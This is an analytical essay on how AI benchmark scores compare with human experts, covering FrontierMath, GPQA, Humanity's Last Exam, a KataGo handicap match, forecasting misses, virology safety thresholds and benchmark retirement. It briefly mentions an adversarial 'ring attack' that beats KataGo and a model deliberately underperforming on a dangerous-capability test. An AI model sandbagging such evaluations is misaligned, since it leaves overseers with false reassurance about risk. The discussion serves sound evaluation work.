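People and AI systems can't take a test under identical conditions. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI lets a model process up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem and write and run Python code. A mathematician couldn't produce nearly as much text. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the tester claims. To show that a system is cheaper than a specialist, the tester should compare total costs. To show that it reasons better, the tester should give both sides the same reference material and software, and give people enough time that more wouldn't improve their scores.

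Search tools help especially on tests of rare knowledge. A system that can look things up while it answers Humanity's Last Exam has an advantage over one that can't, and over a specialist who works from memory. Leaderboards sometimes list results with and without search side by side.

A single score also doesn't show how performance changes with the token or time budget. Humanity's Last Exam compared answers of different lengths and found that accuracy rose steadily as models used more reasoning tokens, up to about 16,000, and then fell. A company that reports a score at one setting may have picked the setting with the best result, while the human panel got only one time limit. Results for both models and humans at several budgets would show whether the models' lead depends on that choice.

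A system that is worse than experts can appear to beat them if its developer runs the test several times and reports only the best score. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and a panel of experts scores 64%. The system will score about 60% on a typical run, but the best of ten runs will average about 67%.

Allowing several attempts at each question has an even larger effect. A system that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in four tries 76% of the time, if the tries are independent. The 76% is a fair figure only if a user could tell which try was right. If the task has a verifier that is quick to run, the user can check all four tries and keep one that passes. The success should then count, as long as the cost includes the failed tries. For a medical diagnosis, the user would have four conflicting answers and no way to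 choose among them, so the 30% is the relevant figure.

### A worked example: is KataGo better than any human at Go?

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the AI KataGo 2–1 in a series where he received a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points. Before the series, Shin said that it was currently impossible to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

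Construct validity is hardly a problem here, because the claim is about winning games of Go and the test consists of games of Go. The evidence on even games is strong but indirect. Wang and colleagues note that an older program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. If the games were independent, its chance of winning each one was probably at least 86%. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo early in its development and has become much stronger since.

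Shin's victory is consistent with this. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, the latter margin reported in the Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Both margins are smaller than the handicap, so KataGo gained ground even in the games it lost. This is only rough evidence, because a player who is ahead can give up points for safety. Three games are also too few to show with much precision how large the handicap should be. Two wins out of three are consistent with any chance of winning from about 9% to 99%, and Shin did not claim that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones. But the result suggests that analysts who thought even six might be necessary were too pessimistic.

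The claim of more than human ability is much weaker when the opponent looks for weaknesses. The ring attack let a human expert beat versions of KataGo that were far stronger than any professional in normal play. KataGo was also failing on easy positions, since people can learn to defend against the attack from a short explanation. Wu says that KataGo now handles most of these positions correctly, but earlier repairs also seemed to work until someone trained a new adversary.

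KataGo had no privileged access, because it learns by playing against itself and has no answer key to see. If anyone had such an advantage, it was Shin, who spent months studying KataGo before the series. Top players have also trained with AI for a decade, and the commentator Park Jung-sang thought that without this training, the match would have been difficult even with three stones.

The time limits also favoured Shin. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin had five hours for the final game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. At that limit, KataGo would have used at most about 48 minutes in the second game, which lasted 290 moves and was the longest for which reports give a clear time. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says that KataGo could reportedly consider 26,000 variations in 20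 seconds, so it did not need long. A claim that KataGo is stronger in even games doesn't depend on giving it extra time.

This evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that KataGo is better than the best living player at ordinary, even games of Go. It does not support the claim that no human can beat KataGo. That claim would need evidence that skilled attackers had trained new adversaries against the current version and found no trick that a person could copy.

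## Using the scores as warning: forecasts, safety thresholds and retirement

GPQA, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam now have score histories long enough to check whether the scores gave useful warning of what AI later did outside the tests.

### How quickly the scores rose

| | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2023 | November 2024 | July 2025 | January 2025 |
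| Best score at launch | 39% | Under 2% | About 5% | 8.5% (text-only questions) |
| AI passed a measured expert level | September 2024 | Unclear, because the only human baseline covers 23 questions | No human baseline | No human baseline |
| Near saturation | Late 2025 | Getting close in June 2026 | September 2026 | Not reached |
| Recent high score | Above 90% | 87% (June 2026, version 2) | 100% (end of September 2026, version 2) | 55.5% (August 2026, text-only questions) |

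AI passed specialists on GPQA ten months after the benchmark's release. OpenAI had recruited people with doctorates to answer the questions in GPQA's Diamond subset, and they scored about 70%. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that its o1 model had scored 78%. The site that hosts Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* gives the expert level for Diamond as 65%, but that figure comes from a wider set of GPQA questions. It is too low for Diamond, which consists mostly of questions that specialists answered correctly.

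FrontierMath's Tier 4 had the shortest useful life. Epoch AI added it because models were getting through the first three tiers. The problem writers, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, spent weeks on each one. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) describes what happened in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). At launch, all the models together had solved three of the 50 problems, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

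Some of the rise came from changes to the test. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives scores from June 2026 on the corrected problems, so they do not belong on the same chart line as earlier scores. The 25% that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024 is also hard to compare with other scores. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran that test itself, possibly with more computing power than Epoch used, and possibly on an early set of 180 problems rather than Epoch's 290.

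Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer than Tier 4, but Claude Fable 5's score of 55.5% understates how close models are to the highest valid score. Audits of the exam's answer key imply that this maximum is between 74% and 85%. If so, Claude Fable 5 already had between 65% and 75% of the points that a perfect system could earn.

### What people predicted

In the first version of their paper, Phan and colleagues said that models could plausibly exceed 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. In July 2025, xAI reported 50.7% on the text-only questions for Grok 4 Heavy, which ran several agents in parallel with search and code. Without tools, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% that November. The forecast therefore came true five months early under generous conditions but failed under those Phan and colleagues had used for their own tests. The version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level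 academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, omits the forecast and says only that benchmarks saturate quickly.

Forecasts for FrontierMath underestimated how quickly AI would improve. When the benchmark launched, Terence Tao thought AI might not solve its hardest problems for several years. Those were Tier 3 problems, and models had saturated the harder Tier 4 within 22 months. Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. 量子位 notes that people now quote this line mockingly.

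Tao's forecast a year later was better. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, from late 2025, he predicted that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures, a few of them high-profile. He was right about the pattern, but the first sweep, OpenAI's release of October 2026, came sooner than "a few years" suggests and solved hundreds of problems rather than thousands.

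The largest recorded forecasting miss concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post by thezvi, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

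These examples probably exaggerate how bad forecasters are, because people repeat failed forecasts of "decades" and forget the ones that were about right. It would be fairer to ask what a simple method would have predicted from the scores available at the time.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. It solved 15 of 48 problems, including four that no model had solved before. From about 5% at launch, the log-odds had risen by 2.1 in six and a half months, or 0.33 a month. Here is what a reader would have predicted by continuing that trend, or by continuing the rise in percentage points instead:

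| Tier 4 score | Predicted from log-odds | Predicted from percentages | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | October 2026 | April 2027 | June 2026 |
| 97.6% | March 2027 | June 2027 | September 2026 |

The log-odds forecast was four to six months too late, and the straight-line forecast in percentages was nine or ten months too late. Neither deserves much trust, because both started from only two or three solved problems and correcting the answer key helped raise the later scores. But both would have been much closer than "decades", and anyone could have made them with a calculator.

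### Did the scores rise before real results arrived?

Predicting a benchmark score matters only if the score says something about events outside the benchmark. For mathematics, the two records look like this:

| 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | AI and unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 Pro scores 31% | AI solves some of the easier Erdős problems |
| March | GPT-5.4 Pro scores 38% | First solution in FrontierMath: Open Problems |
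| May | Epoch AI announces that about a third of FrontierMath's problems may be faulty | OpenAI disproves the unit distance conjecture, open since 1946 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 scores 88% on version 2 | – |
| July and August | – | A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture; ten results from OpenAI |
| September | GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on version 2 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem |
| October | – | OpenAI releases solutions to 372 problems |
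| November | – | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The useful warning came as scores climbed through the middle of the scale. The 31% score in January came four months before AI disproved the unit distance conjecture and ten months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated on 12 September, four days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, so anyone who waited for saturation got no warning of that result.

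Errors in the answer key also meant that GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% understated how close AI was to research mathematics, just when a clear warning would have been most useful.

Public scores also lag behind companies' internal models. An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and an internal version of Astra produced the ten results that the company announced on 1 August, but Astra's Tier 4 score became news only in September. Outsiders can get early warning from a benchmark only if someone runs it on a company's best model before release and tells them the result.

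A benchmark's value as a warning also depends on how often someone runs it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, and Fable 5 scored 88% in June. A regulator who tested Anthropic's models once a year could have missed the entire increase.

One field and one wave of results cannot show how often a rising score would be a false alarm, but the mathematical results themselves are not in doubt. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tracks the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of them in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. That is a pace of 64 a year, compared with an earlier average of less than one and a single-year record of four.

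Ranking problems by mentions is a good safeguard because it stops an AI company from choosing the list to suit its model. But the count does not separate what AI did alone from what people did with a lot of help from it, so it is better evidence of how fast mathematics changed than of what a model can do unaided.

A count like this also needs a record of the normal rate. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's Erdős website changed from "open" to "solved" from January 2024 to August 2025, which is between five and six a month, before the recent wave. Some of those problems had been solved years earlier and someone had only just found or checked the solution, so crediting AI with every change of status would count old discoveries as new.

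OpenAI's October release needs similarly careful reading. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions lowers the success rate from 9.3% to about 5.9% of the problems attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%, but the two sets of problems may not have been equally hard.

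One objection was that AI might be good only at finding counterexamples, which are often easy to check once found. Leech and colleagues put counterexamples at 21% of the October results. djbinder found about the same share among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, and a slightly higher share, 25%, among human results of the past decade. So AI's ability carried over from FrontierMath's questions to general proofs, although models can find some FrontierMath answers without a proof. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. A builder who wants early warning should have experts read some of the solutions, since the score does not show a change from shortcuts to solutions like this one.

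Only some mathematicians took the scores as a warning. A reporter spoke to more than 20 of them at their largest international congress in late July 2026, about six weeks after Fable 5 scored 88%, for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. A fair number seemed to expect AI to keep assisting them rather than replace them. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was confident that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do, and had decided to join OpenAI's safety team.

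### When a measured gain shrinks on the way to the product

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

A bottleneck could produce this pattern. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes:

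0.36 / 2.8 + 0.64 ≈ 0.77

of the original time, so a team can release about 30% more. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the team could release only 56% more. The 36% is invented, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang may have found other causes, but the calculation shows why a test of coding alone can be accurate and still give a poor forecast of how much software people will get. The flat downloads suggest a further limit, since people have only so much use for new programs.

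Mathematics has fewer steps between the tested ability and the result. A correct proof establishes the theorem, even if it is poorly explained. A forecaster can therefore ask what else has to happen after a system does what the benchmark measures. If the result also depends on a clinical trial or customer demand, a rising score is much weaker evidence of when the effects will arrive.

Yudkowsky draws a more worrying lesson from the Riemann hypothesis. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He also makes the strong point that people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign decades in advance, so nobody can say that AI's supporters picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. His claim about making better AI is less certain, because some steps in AI research have no definite test,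 such as choosing which experiments are worth running. But a company can measure whether a new training method lowers costs or raises scores, so part of AI research is closer to mathematics than to selling software.

### Safety thresholds based on expert ability

Developers also use expert scores to judge whether a model is dangerous. The best-known test of this kind is the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory methods and working out why an experiment has gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out openly hazardous material, but the knowledge tested could help people cause harm as well as prevent it.

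The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how one developer used the test on its AI model, Beam. Beam took only 107 of the full version's 279 questions, because the other 172 need images. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107. The report places Beam among the best models on this kind of knowledge but notes that the test does not measure whether a model can help someone carry out a biological attack from start to finish. Beam's developer also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which still tests knowledge but is closer to the danger because it concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

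A low score on such a test is stronger evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. Suppose a model needs expert-level knowledge of laboratory work to be dangerous. If it scores well below experts, it lacks that knowledge, and its developer has a reason to call it safe for now. If it scores above them, the developer can no longer give that reason. But an attacker would also need materials, equipment, practical skill and a way round the model's safeguards, none of which the test measures.

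An example with invented numbers shows how lopsided this is. Before the test, an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would outscore the experts 95% of the time, and a harmless one 60% of the time, because many harmless models also answer virology questions well.

| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% |
| Scores below experts | 5% |
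| Scores above experts | 40% |

A low score is very reassuring here, but a high score raises the estimate by only ten points. As models improve, almost all of them beat the experts, and the evaluator no longer learns anything from the test.

The reassurance depends on testers getting the model's best performance. If poor prompts, missing tools or deliberate underperformance made a dangerous model score below experts 25% of the time instead of 5%, such a score would still leave a 21% chance that the model is dangerous.

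A more basic problem is that experts may be the wrong comparison. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set its "High" threshold for biology at meaningfully helping novices, people with only basic technical training, to make known threats. A novice might score close to zero on the VCT, and could still learn a great deal from a model that scored 15%, below the experts' 21.1%. An uplift study with novices is much better evidence for this threshold. The expert comparison suits the framework's "Critical" threshold better, since part of that threshold concerns helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat.

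Developers have already had to decide with only half of this argument left. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, also as a precaution and without definite proof. Both companies treated the loss of reassurance as enough reason to act, which is sensible when the harm could be very large and an uplift study takes months.

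From that point, the frameworks require evidence about safeguards instead of ability, and a higher VCT score doesn't provide it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a "High" model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development too. Anthropic's ASL-3 combined limits on misuse with security against model theft. Testers have to find out whether a determined person can get a harmful answer past the safeguards, how quickly the company would notice, and whether someone could steal the model and remove the safeguards.

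A developer that sets a safety threshold by expert ability should therefore write down in advance what will happen when a model passes it. Otherwise, when a model scores high on a virology test, the company may be tempted to commission a harder one and call the model safe because it fails the new test. A harder test can be useful, for example to detect whether a model could help experts, but failing it doesn't show that the model can't help novices.

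### When to retire a test

Artificial Analysis had moved Humanity's Last Exam to its legacy list by October 2026, even though the best score on its leaderboard that August was only 55.5%. GPQA Diamond, on the same list, was saturated by then, but Humanity's Last Exam was not, at least by its raw score.

The index description on the public methodology page doesn't explain the new arrangement, but there seem to be good reasons for it. The top three scores on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were 55.5%, 54.9% and 54.4%, and the second and third came from the same model, Claude Opus 5, at different settings. With 2,158 questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about 1.5 points, or somewhat less if the models tend to fail the same questions. These scores were therefore too close to show reliably which was best. Errors in the answer key made small gaps even harder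 to interpret, and developers had been able to see the public questions for more than a year.

The replacement, HLE-Diamond, has only 1,000 questions, which raises the standard error of a difference in scores to about 2.2 points. Suppose a fifth of the answers in the old exam's key are wrong and all of those in the new one are right. The old exam would shrink a true gap of five points to about four, but it would still detect the gap slightly more easily than the new exam because it has more questions. A cleaner key gives more confidence that the gap reflects ability and not a tendency to match the key's errors. This assumes that the new key is in fact cleaner and that the questions are otherwise alike.

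Artificial Analysis routinely replaces tests. Its legacy list also includes older versions of CritPt, a physics test, and of the programming tests FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, and its main index uses newer versions of each. Five of the nine tests in that index are private. Developers may be able to train on HLE-Diamond, which is not private, so it could need replacing sooner than those five.

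These rules would make retirement less arbitrary:

1. Decide at launch what will trigger a review. A reasonable trigger is that the best systems from at least three developers are within noise of one another, or that the best score is within five points of the highest valid one.
2. Check the answer key before replacing the test. A test that seems stuck may only need repair, as FrontierMath did.
3. Run the old and new tests on the same models for a while. Without this overlap, nobody can tell whether a lower score on the new test means harder questions or a weaker model.
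4. Keep the old scores online, with the version, tools, number of attempts and question set for each. The argument over whether models passed 50% on Humanity's Last Exam in 2025 comes down to these details.
5. Release the private questions once nobody needs them for testing, unless they contain dangerous information. Outsiders can then check the key and the scores that people relied on.

Tier 4's best score would have been high enough by itself to trigger a review under the first rule in September 2026. The ranking of the models was already doubtful by then. 量子位 lists Fable 5 at 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 97.6%, but with 43 problems the standard error of that difference is about five points. Astra was probably better at mathematics, as its results on open problems suggest, but the seven-point gap was weak evidence of that.

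A test retired from one use can also remain useful for another. Developers can run GPQA on every new version of a model to check that a change has not damaged its knowledge of science, and a sudden fall from 93% to 80% would be a useful warning. Humanity's Last Exam can still measure how closely a model's stated confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. The models tested at launch had calibration errors between 73% and 89%, where zero is ideal. GPT-5 had an error of 50%, so it was still badly overconfident even after accuracy had tripled.

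A safety test stops being useful as reassurance before it loses its other uses. Once models routinely beat virologists on the VCT, a developer should stop citing the test as evidence that a new model is safe, even if the scores still differ enough to rank models. The developer can still use the test to detect when a small or cheap model reaches the same level, because that changes how many people can get the ability and whether anyone can withdraw it later.
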